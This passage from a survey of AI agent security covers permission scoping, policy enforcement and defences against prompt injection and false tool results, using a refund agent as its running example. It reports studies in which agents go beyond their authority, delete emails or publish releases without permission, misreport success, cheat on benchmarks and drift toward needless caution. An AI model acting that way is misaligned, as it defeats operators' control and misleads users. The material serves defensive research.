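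Agents also rely heavily on being told their limits. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which removing the sentence that stated what the agent was authorised to do raised the rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. A clear instruction therefore helps, but only while it stays in the agent's context.

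### Narrowing authority for each task

A task-scoped credential works for one job and then expires. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) treats an agent's permanent permissions as an upper bound, which each request can narrow but never widen. A request to show some records, for example, justifies reading them but not exporting or deleting them. For the broken kettle, the runtime could issue a token that permits one refund on order 1182, up to $60, to the original card, within ten minutes. Software other than the agent must set these limits, because an agent that set its own could grant itself more authority than the task needs.

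If the agent has its own account, the shop can limit it or shut it off without affecting staff. When an agent borrows a person's login, the service can't tell which of them acted, and the agent may reveal information that only that person should see. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical finance chief's agent that answers questions in a shared chat channel, where it could disclose salaries that the other members may not see. To prevent this, the agent should use only the permissions that everyone in the channel has. The same rule prevents the confused deputy problem at the refund desk. The order service should check the customer's permissions as well as the agent's, so that the customer can't use the agent to open the neighbour's order.

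A closed list of tools keeps an agent's authority from growing without approval. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), the program that connects to a tool server verifies the server's identity, then calls only the tools its owner approved in advance.

An agent that might come across stray credentials should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks it can reach. If the script tool runs in a sandbox without the payment key, the agent can't use the key, whatever it has read or concluded. A separate service can hold the key and make approved payments for the agent. Jing and colleagues find in their survey that recent designs increasingly separate an agent's planning from its ability to act, and enforce the separation through the system's structure instead of prompts. Agents sometimes look for ways around a restriction, so it should be enforced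 where they can't change it.

### Policies checked outside the model

A policy-enforcement system decides whether to allow each tool call before it runs. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, and ordinary software blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A logic solver checks each proposal. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, while those that add any require approval.

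At the refund desk, the first policy might allow a refund of up to $200 on order 1182. After the agent reads that the kettle cost $60, the model can lower the limit to $60 automatically. If the model proposed allowing bank transfers too, a person would have to approve the change.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that place an attacker's instructions in text the agent reads. With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the other benchmark. In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user. When a security-conscious person reviewed the policies instead, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo.

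*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules that people usually write in advance. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, before a transfer, if the recipient isn't a family member, the system asks the user. In tests with a simulated household robot, such rules cut the completion rate for hazardous tasks to zero in all ten categories. Without them, the rate was as high as 78.57% in one category. Success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26% with the rules.

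Wang and colleagues report that the rules caught more than 90% of unsafe programs written by a coding agent. Their counts show 333 rule violations among 422 attempted programs, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% after excluding two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the requested flaw. Some rules written by a language model were too crude. One banned the robot from pouring anything, which would also stop it from watering a plant.

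Sharma and colleagues compared five defences on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. They asked each defence about thousands of possible calls, including ones that the agent never made, because a low attack rate may only mean that the agent ignored the attacker. Besides Progent, they tested CaMeL, which tracks where data came from; AC4A, which writes one policy per task; Permission Assistant, which judges calls one at a time; and Claude Code's Auto mode, which does the same in a commercial product. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions:

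| Defence | Leakage | Required calls allowed | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | 92.4% | 89.0% |

The first four differ too little in leakage to rank. Auto mode clearly allowed more, although its score covers only the calls its agent attempted. For comparison, a simple list of permitted tool names leaked 35.5%. Such a list fails, for example, in a task where the agent has to raise a standing rent payment and an attacker wants it to redirect another standing payment to a different account. Both calls use the same tool, so only a rule about the arguments can separate them.

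### Does tight control get in the way?

AC4A's result supports the most common objection to least privilege, that it stops agents from doing useful work. The agent's task completion rate was 35 percentage points lower with this defence in place. A shop would probably switch the defence off if it lost a third of its automated refunds.

But Progent leaked about as much as AC4A without reducing task completion, so the size of any reduction depends on how well the permissions fit the task. When Sharma and colleagues ran Progent without its updates, leakage rose from 10.3% to 16.1%, while the share of required calls it allowed barely changed. The updates had removed authority that the tasks didn't need. A weaker model fits permissions less well. With Claude Haiku 4.5 making the decisions, Progent reduced task completion by about five points.

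However, a perfect fit may be impossible. Even a list written from the benchmark's own solutions allowed every required call in only 71 of 92 tasks. In *OverAct* (2026), people judged 340 tool calls that went beyond the literal request and considered 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. A shop that blocks all such calls will therefore lose some help its customers would have liked.

The other objection is that if the runtime asks about every doubtful action, people get tired and start clicking "yes". Microsoft's testers found that human approval often gave weak protection, and Progent's perfect result with manual review assumed an alert reviewer. False alarms make fatigue more likely. In a test made up entirely of risky requests, AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 programs, of which a person judged 58 harmless. The share of false alarms would be much larger in ordinary work, where most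 requests are innocent.

One response is to ask users for approval less often. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates added permissions and so needed approval. Software can also make some of the decisions, though it makes mistakes. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's permission classifier reduced the number of requests to users but missed 17% of 52 actions that went too far.

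Firm limits reduce the need for approval more reliably, because they keep the losses from many mistakes small enough to accept. With the daily limit in place, the shop can let the agent refund $60 to the original card without approval. Staff can then focus on cases such as a new payee, a $450 claim or a request to raise the limit.

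## What happens when the evidence looks sound but is false?

An order record can be complete and correctly formatted but still wrong. Checking the row count or schema won't reveal the error, as it could for a truncated record, because nothing is missing. Xu (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, tried to detect faulty tool results by measuring how likely a model found each one. The measure clearly detected incomplete results, but only some of the inconsistent ones.

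False information can reach the refund agent in several ways:

| Kind | At the refund desk | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale record | Staff refunded the kettle this morning, but the order record doesn't show it yet | The payment database |
| False success message | The refund tool returns "success", but no money has moved | The payment database, read after the request |
| Mistaken search result | The policy search returns last year's policy | The current policy |
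| Poisoned document | A customer uploads a forged repair report | A call to the repair shop |
| Corrupted memory | A saved note lists a customer's claim as a manager's approval | The manager's original message |
| Another agent's claim | A returns agent reports that the kettle is back, without checking | The warehouse's own scan |

### Did the agent see the contradiction in time?

Suppose the agent emails a customer that a refund has gone through when it hasn't. It may have seen the unchanged balance and ignored it, checked the balance only after sending the email, or never checked at all. These failures need different remedies even though they produce the same email. SSCBench, built by He and colleagues, is meant to tell them apart.

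They call an observation valid counterevidence if it meets five conditions:

- **Authority:** its source is at least as authoritative as the source of the false information.
- **Entity:** it concerns the same order, customer or reservation.
- **Scope:** it concerns the same state or request. A balance from before the refund request can't refute a success message about that request.
- **Independence:** the tester's fault hasn't altered it to match the falsehood.
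- **Sufficiency:** together with what the agent already knows about the task, it is enough to contradict the falsehood.

Facts that only the tester knows don't count, and neither do the agent's own statements.

Let T_E be the step at which counterevidence has fully entered the agent's context, and T_S the step at which the agent first uses the affected fact in a message, tool call or handoff. The counterevidence is in time only if T_E < T_S. If it never appears, T_E is infinite. A run adopts the falsehood if at least one of its messages or actions treats it as true. Because T_S includes correct uses of the fact, it exists even in runs that avoid the falsehood, so a tester can compare them with runs that adopt it.

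The benchmark has 120 cases from τ-bench's shop and airline, 30 for each of four faults. A case qualified only if an agent could have found counterevidence before first use through its normal tools. Five agents took part, running on DeepSeek's Flash and V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, and Claude Sonnet 5. Three of them repeated each case three times, which brought the total to 1,191 faulted runs. The main results use one run per agent and case:

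| Fault | False information | Counterevidence | Arrived before first use | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReturnDate | A return flight dated before the outward flight | The outward date in the same record | 149 of 149 | 149 of 149 |
| PaySource | The wrong type of payment method | The payment identifier in the same record | 150 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
| ItemOption | The wrong version of an ordered product | The product record, once matched to the item | 40 of 91 | 47 of 58 |
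| WriteEffect | A success message for a change that never happened | The reservation, read again afterwards | 57 of 141 | 101 of 141 |

(The adoption figure for ItemOption leaves out control cases.)

In ReturnDate, every agent could see the contradiction but accepted an impossible date anyway. WriteEffect is harder to interpret because the agent has to check the reservation to find the contradiction. Of the 101 runs that adopted the false success message, 57 never saw the unchanged reservation. Of the 44 that did, only 17 saw it before first using the message, and the other 27 saw it afterwards.

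A tester can therefore conclude that a false success message got into the agent's work in 72% of runs (101 of 141). The stronger claim, that agents disregard evidence they have already seen, rests on the 57 runs in which the evidence came in time. Agents adopted the falsehood in 17 of those (30%). They also adopted it in 27 other runs, but those should not be counted as cases of ignored evidence because the agents did not have the evidence when they made the mistake.

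Even the 30% figure isn't typical of the agents tested, because the published counts imply that DeepSeek Flash produced 13 or 14 of the 17 runs. GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation first in all 29 of its runs and adopted the falsehood once. V4 Pro never read it in 30 runs, so its 30 failures don't show how it would handle a contradiction. V4 Pro's owner should make it read the reservation first, but that wouldn't be enough for Flash, which often disregards what it reads.

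These comparisons don't prove that early evidence prevents mistakes, because agents that check early may be more careful in other ways. A paired experiment by He and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They removed a cue that encouraged agents to read the reservation back. Agents then read it back in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and never before first use. Adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115.

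Late evidence still has some value. The agent no longer endorsed the falsehood at the end of 26 of the 27 runs in which it saw the evidence late, but it still did in 14 of the 17 runs in which it saw the evidence in time. However, correcting a belief doesn't undo an email already sent, and the benchmark didn't measure whether anyone repaired the earlier effects.

These failures are hard to detect from logs alone. An adapted version of AgentRx, a tool that diagnoses agent runs, detected 93% of the cases where an agent adopted false evidence when counterevidence had come in time, but only 9% when it never appeared.

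### One false page among many true ones

A database usually has an authoritative record that an agent can read back, but on the web the agent has to work out which page to believe. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 research tasks, each with two separate chains of records that lead to the same answer. One task asks which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No record names the supplier, so the agent has to combine certificates with delivery times. A second version of each task adds a single ordinary-looking document that states a wrong answer.

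| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record in every run with the false page, but it stopped searching earlier. Its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of runs in which it retrieved a complete chain of records fell from 45% to 16%. When the researchers gave it all the records together with the false page, it answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly. It could weigh the evidence well enough, but it usually stopped collecting evidence once it found a page with an answer.

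A simple model shows how often stopping early can lead an agent to repeat a false claim. Suppose the agent needs m more searches to refute the claim, has a probability s of stopping before each one, and repeats the claim if it stops. Even if it always answers correctly once it has the refutation, it gives the false answer with probability 1 − (1 − s)^m. With four searches left and a 20% chance of stopping before each one, this probability is 59%.

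The tasks favour the false answer because only the false page answers the question directly. When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a true report that also stated the answer, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63 out of 100. Agents should therefore do better on questions that reliable pages answer directly, though 37 failures in 100 is still a lot for one false document.

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, placed a false article at the top of the first search results in an invented web of 15,476 articles. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. The model made 6.6 tool calls on average, compared with 6.5 without the false article, and all six models tested remained confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the article and 93% with it. The human sample was small and the models date from 2024 and 2025, but the comparison shows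 that the questions were answerable.

Unlike tests set in fabricated worlds, where a model cannot answer from memory, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions they might already be able to answer. The researchers altered web search results, document summaries from a second agent, and the results of calculations. When the false content was plausible, 14 models passed it on in 68.0% of cases for searches, 40.1% for summaries and 35.5% for calculations. Models switched to the false answer on 56.4% of the questions they had answered correctly without the search tool. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, passed on false search results about half the time.

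Some of this trust is reasonable, because a model's memory of who leads a country goes out of date and a search is supposed to correct it. In some runs, though, agents named "11" as the German chancellor because a search result did, which is harder to excuse. Agents accepted such unrelated answers in 12.6% of cases.

The agents often noticed that something was wrong. When two Qwen models adopted a false calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of runs and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. Across searches and calculations, however, only 4.2% of the answers that passed on false content included a warning to the user. Six models adopted 40.2% of the false calculations when a tool returned them but 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs, although the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

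Stale records can cause similar problems even when nobody has published anything false. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave a personal assistant an expired and a current record for the same contact, and a user who asked for the expired one. Across nine models, the share of these tasks handled correctly ranged from 23% to 80%. In shop tasks where a customer's email address matched an account but the name didn't, the range was 12% to 73%. A model's score on one kind of conflict doesn't show how well it will handle another. Gemini 3 Flash did best with the stale contacts but handled only 7% of tasks correctly in a third set, where the user's request relied on a false claim about the world.

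### Two sources, or one source twice?

The natural defence against a false source is to check a second one. How much this helps depends on whether the second source could be wrong independently of the first.

Suppose the refund agent thinks a returned kettle is as likely as not to have reached the warehouse, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. A source that is right 90% of the time then reports that it has arrived. The report is nine times as likely if the kettle is there (0.9) as if it isn't (0.1), so the odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If a second, independent source with the same reliability agrees, the odds are multiplied by nine again to 81 to 1, a probability of 81/82, or 98.8%. But if the second source copied the first, it would have agreed whether the kettle was there or not, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 and the probability at 90%.

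Many real sources are only partly independent. If the second source copies the first half the time and checks for itself the other half, it will agree with a correct first report 95% of the time and with an incorrect one 55% of the time. When the two agree, the odds that the report is correct rise from 9 to 1 to about 15.5 to 1 (9 × 0.95/0.55), a probability of 94%.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the same effect for three agreeing reports from one source, each 65% reliable. The three count as 3.0 independent reports when the correlation between their correctness is 0, 1.7 when it is 0.3, 1.3 when it is 0.6, and 1.0 when they are pure copies.

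In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) linked 18.9% of 200,000 news articles to a near-copy at another outlet. They then showed models false claims about invented people, which no model could check from memory. The small model phi4 accepted the claim in 21% of cases after a single report and in 90% after three identical reprints from different outlets. For Llama 3.2, the figures were 6% and 71%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less sensitive to identical copies, with figures of 64% and 76%, a difference that could be chance, but it accepted every false claim that came in three different wordings. Rewording a story is easy, so different wording is weak evidence of separate reporting.

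A research agent can trust false evidence even when none of its sources is lying. *LaunderBench* (2026) describes an agent that calls a town's founding date "widely documented" when every page traces back to one anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. In medicine, reviewers avoid counting the same evidence several times by linking all the papers that come from one clinical trial and treating the trial as the unit of evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that language models give too much weight to papers that come from the same trial.

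Groups of agents have the same weakness. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three agents sharing a model, a search index or an upstream tool may supply much less evidence than three independent sources. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave one of three agents a false passage and had the group debate a question. Debate never did significantly better than a majority vote among three separate answers, one of them from a misinformed agent. On moral questions it scored 7 to 12 percentage points lower than voting, because the misinformed agent persuaded others that would otherwise have outvoted it. Debate helped only when most of the agents were misinformed.

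Delegation is even riskier, because the agent in charge may never see the original text. When a second agent read a long document and reported a false claim about it, the models Yang and colleagues tested repeated the claim in 94.7% of cases.

### False claims and hidden instructions

The false pages in these experiments make claims but contain no commands, and the agent's mistake is to believe the claims. In indirect prompt injection, the retrieved text contains instructions, which the model follows as if they came from its user or operator. For example, a forged repair report that describes a cracked kettle makes a false claim, while a report with a hidden instruction to refund a different card is an injection. *SafeSearch* (2025) tests search agents for injection separately from other risks of unreliable websites, such as covert advertising.

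This difference affects which defences work. Commands in retrieved text carry no authority, so a runtime can try to stop them from triggering actions, and limits on tool calls contain the damage if that fails. The attacks that Progent blocked in the tests described earlier relied on such commands. But the agent can't ignore all retrieved text, because it needs the repair report to decide the claim. A filter that looks for commands will pass the forged description of the crack, and a $60 refund to the original card is within the limits, so only evidence about the kettle can show that the payment is wrong.

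### What the safeguards cost

A provenance label records where a piece of information came from and who has checked it. Without one, an agent can mistake an unverified claim for an approval, as in the vendor payment from *AgentDoG2*. But agents make limited use of labels. In a test by Yang and colleagues, marking false search results as "low" reliability reduced adoption only from 75.4% to 70.3%. In *DRNOISE*, presenting the false claim as a hedged forum post instead of a trade review had more effect, reducing GPT-5.4's adoption from 84% to 54% of the tasks it could otherwise solve.

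Labels can also make a model reject true claims. When Metales and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro that three reports were reprints of one wire story, it rejected every claim, true or false, even though it accepted 64% of lies based on a single unlabelled report. The label had acted as a warning, and a shop that relied on it would turn away honest customers. A claimed source can sway a model even when nothing authenticates it, so the runtime should attach the label where a document's author can't edit it.

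Reading back after a write adds the least overhead of any remedy for false success messages, at one extra call. The read must use a record that the faulty tool didn't produce, such as the payment database. The runtime should check that record and hold the email until the payment appears, because DeepSeek Flash often read the unchanged reservation and still reported success. On the web, there is often no such record to read.

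Telling agents to verify evidence helps somewhat. In tests by Yang and colleagues, telling agents to check conflicting results with further tool calls lowered the adoption of false calculations from 40.2% to 30.4%, and of false search results from 75.4% to 70.0%, without reducing accuracy on good data. Telling them to compare results with what they already knew lowered the adoption of false search results to 67.6%, but accuracy on correct results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Instructions that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to 67 and 64, but the researchers wrote them knowing what the false pages looked like.

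Independent confirmation is a stronger check but has greater drawbacks. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues tested a rule that accepted a claim only after two apparently separate sources had reported it. The rule rejected half of all true claims because only one source had reported them. It also accepted 57% of the copied lies. Their software recognised 92% of lightly edited copies, but an attacker who sends ten copies has a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) that at least one will pass as a new source.

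Showing a model one report from each group of copies and letting it judge was a better compromise. Four models accepted copied lies 10 to 24 percentage points less often, and true claims at most 4.2 points less often. The method still depends on finding the copies. A detector based on names and figures caught most rewrites by language models but only 17% of articles that journalists had derived from a shared source. No copy detector can catch two people who agree on a lie and write it up separately.

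Telling a model to count each source once can make it discard good evidence. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction almost perfectly. When the reports from one source had erred independently, discarding that evidence made their probability estimates less accurate. Claude Haiku 5.5 also lost accuracy in that case, but gained accuracy when the reports were pure copies.

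Finally, the agent can decline to decide. When Metales and colleagues allowed the answer "unsure", phi4 chose it for 68% of the lies backed by a single report, but for only 4% of those backed by three copies. Allowing abstention therefore doesn't protect against an agent that counts copies as separate sources. Abstaining can also waste good evidence. One model that Shah and Ozgur tested declined to give a full answer because its data was "incomplete", although several of the available articles contained what it needed.

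The shop can set the threshold by comparing the expected loss with the cost of a check. If the agent is 90% sure that it owes $60, paying at once has an expected loss of $6. At 98.8%, the expected loss is about 73 cents. If a staff check costs $2, only the first case is worth checking. An agent that mistakes a copy for a second source will therefore skip checks that would have been worth their cost.

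## How does an agent's behaviour drift out of bounds over time?

An agent can start a task correctly and break a rule 80 steps later, or work well in March and badly in June. Both are drift, a gradual departure from required behaviour. Within one run, the model stays the same while its context changes. Over months, the company or its suppliers change the model, instructions, tools or data, and staff change how closely they check the results. Restarting the task helps distinguish the two kinds of drift, because a new run clears the old context but leaves a changed model or tool in place.

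### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent and the agent never repairs an error. The chance that it completes t steps without an error is then p^t. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If the agent repairs half its errors, the chance of finishing with no unrepaired errors is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%.

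*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that an agent's success rate falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is its accuracy per step. An agent that is 99% accurate per step therefore reaches a 50% success rate after 69 steps. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends this tenfold, to 693 steps.

However, the steps are probably not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task needs no planning, yet accuracy per turn fell as the conversation grew. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Models that reasoned before answering mostly avoided this effect.

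The 37% could therefore be too high or too low. If accuracy starts at 99% and falls steadily to 97% by step 100, only about 13% of runs will be free of errors. If instead nine runs in ten contain no errors and the tenth has a 10% error rate at every step, the average accuracy is still 99% per step, but 90% of runs are free of errors. Measuring success over whole runs is safer than calculating it from single steps.

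### Straying from the usual path

Lee looked for gradual deviation in the 515 model-task pairs where some runs succeeded and others failed. The runs in each pair used the same model on the same task, so neither model ability nor task difficulty can explain the different outcomes.

For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models. A run's score is the number of tools it shares with this list, divided by the number of distinct tools in the run and the list combined. Suppose successful refund runs use the order, policy, refund and email tools. A run that uses a script instead of the policy tool shares three tools out of five, so it scores 0.6.

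Across the 488 pairs with enough data, successful runs scored 0.060 higher than failed ones, a modest difference associated with a success rate about 5 percentage points higher. The difference in scores was not detectable during the first half of a run and became clear only towards the end. After a call to an unusual tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too, compared with a baseline of 18.1%.

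Lee concludes that deviations make further deviations more likely and cause failure. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit the possibility that an agent in trouble for some other reason tries unusual tools to get out of it. Agents also called the same failed tool again after about 47% of errors, which can produce a string of unusual calls without any further deviation. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved factor could affect both the path and the result.

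The proposed remedy is to restart the lowest-scoring third of runs when they are three-quarters complete. Lee estimates that this would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but hasn't tested it. At the refund desk, a restart at that point could also repeat a payment.

### What happens when a rule disappears

An agent can also stay on its task while losing the rules about how to do it. Ying and colleagues built FORGE-Bench, a simulated workplace, to test when this leads to unauthorised actions. They varied three conditions independently:

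- **Pressure:** the instructions add a deadline or another reason to hurry.
- **Lost constraints:** partway through, a summary without the prohibitions replaces the history.
- **Opportunity:** after the permitted steps, a tool for a forbidden action becomes available.

No attacker was involved, and the agent always had a permitted way to finish. The main experiment ran five models in six domains, such as email and software releases, under all eight combinations of conditions. With five repetitions each, this made 1,200 runs. Here are the shares of runs with an unauthorised effect, with 300 runs in each cell:

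| | Forbidden action unavailable | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the context | 0% | 9.3% |
| Rules omitted | 0% | 55.0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since an agent can't take an action that the environment doesn't offer. The informative comparison is between 9.3% and 55.0%. Pressure mattered less, raising violations from 49.3% to 60.7% when the rules were missing and the action was available, though one model's violation rate fell slightly.

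Ying and colleagues then applied all three conditions in ten new domains and found violations in 62% of 250 runs. The rate ranged from 30% to 92% across models and from 20% to 100% across domains. In the customer-refund task it was 48%. When they repeated the 250 runs with the original rules in the context, there were no violations.

In this repetition, the agents kept their full history as well as their rules, so either could explain the lack of violations. Another 100 runs in four of the domains therefore used a summary that included the rules, and again there were no violations. Summaries that omitted the rules led to violations in 87% of runs in those domains. Those runs are already counted in the 62%, and their rate is higher only because the four domains chosen are the ones with the highest rates.

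In one task, the operator asked an agent to plan the restoration of an earlier version of some software, but not to carry out the plan, and to wait for the release owner if a preliminary check failed. When the check failed, the agent asked the owner what to do if its summary included this rule, but the same model restored the old version itself if the summary left the rule out. In another task, an agent reported that a release was on hold, then published the release on the next turn.

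FORGE-Bench shows what agents do once a rule is gone, but not how often they lose one in practice, because Ying and colleagues removed the rules deliberately. They also used simulated tools and made a forbidden action available at the critical moment. Keeping the rules doesn't guarantee compliance either. Agents broke visible rules in 9.3% of the relevant runs in the main experiment, and even zero violations in 250 runs is compatible with a violation rate of up to 1.2%. Removing excess authority is more dependable because it works even when the summary is bad.

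### How often do ordinary summaries lose rules?

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied the summaries that coding agents write in normal use. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, although the agents were instructed to keep constraints in their summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The omissions didn't explain why agents started cheating, because the cheating began before the first summary.

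The same study examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. The next summary omitted 19% of them. It omitted 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a forgotten feature by rereading its files, but a prohibition may appear only in the conversation.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that far fewer instructions survived, only 17% on average. Most of the summarising models they tested were small, and they usually placed a single instruction at the start of a very long transcript, sometimes assembled from unrelated conversations. The 81% survival rate in real sessions is probably closer to what users of a leading coding agent would see.

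Wang and colleagues also linked these losses to what the agent did. They told an agent to suggest emails to delete, but "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its history was summarised, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions to 13, so a missing instruction was not the only cause.

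Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine tasks and found that summarising raised violations of a company's own policies, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing secret keys, rose by only 6 points. Models have already learned many of these norms in training, but they can't have learned there that a particular shop caps refunds at $200.

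The violation rate also depended on which model wrote the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Summarising did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions and was left intact by the runtime. The shop should therefore keep its $200 limit there, not in an ordinary message or a saved note.

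### Drifting from a visible goal

Agents can also depart from instructions that are still in their context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, introduced a test in which an agent manages a stock portfolio. The agent might be told to maximise profit while facing pressure from emails and news articles to cut carbon emissions. They tested four models from 2024, and all drifted to some extent.

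In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then gave these models the history of a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading tests. A better model that takes over a half-finished task may therefore continue some of the old model's mistakes.

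Drift can also make an agent more cautious than its rules allow. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 requests in a row, a rule to follow, and code containing comments that argued against the rule. One rule told the agents to skip a repeated security check for speed. By the ninth request, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in all ten runs. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the models rarely broke the rule. In the same way, a refund agent that reads many messages about fraud might start demanding receipts that the shop doesn't require.

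A larger study found that agents often overreached without any arguments against the rules. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, gave 13 models 648 tasks, each with a tempting but unauthorised shortcut. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for background. The models that completed the most tasks took unauthorised steps in 43% to 61% of runs. They tended to collect excess data in the first half of a run, and to extend the task or carry on past its end in the second half.

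These rates don't describe ordinary work, because Cao and colleagues kept only tasks whose shortcuts had tempted agents in trial runs. A person who checked 20 of the tasks also found that only 70% had a workable permitted route. The timing partly reflects the design, since the temptations appeared in the results of earlier steps. Much of the overreach was also immediate, as when an agent opens the wrong mailbox on its third call, so it doesn't show drift.

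### Changes between versions

The agent itself may change over months, sometimes without its owner's knowledge. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. The researchers sent the same short request to 189 online model services every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities each model gave for the next fragment of text. They identified 37 suspected changes. The method can detect a change, but it can't show whether the model has become worse at a task such as handling refunds.

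An update can raise a model's average score and still break cases that used to work. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these cases "negative flips". No single warning sign predicts them for every kind of task, and they aren't simply the cases that were hardest for the old model. The shop therefore has to test the cases it cares about.

An agent's behaviour can also change while its model stays the same. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. One was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive" (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). According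 to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change affected different users at different times, so their reports didn't match.

Saved knowledge can go out of date when the tools change. *Experience Rot* (2026) tests whether agents check their environment before reusing past experience. Suppose the refund agent saves a note that the payment service takes amounts in dollars. Unlike a corrupted memory, the note is true when the agent saves it, but an update later switches the service to cents. The agent then enters 60 to refund $60, and the customer receives 60 cents.

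### Telling drift from chance

Early signs of drift are easy to dismiss. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the first complaints during a series of faults in August 2025 were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Fixed regression tests give a clearer comparison than user feedback. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen set of important tasks and past failures whenever the model, instructions, search method or documents change. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends fixing the model version where the supplier allows it and keeping a few reference tasks that reveal changes in characteristic behaviour.

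*RADE* (2026) measures the change between consecutive versions as:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the case to staff. D is the share of requests for which the type differs between versions. D misses changes within a type, so refunds of $80 and $130 would count as the same outcome.

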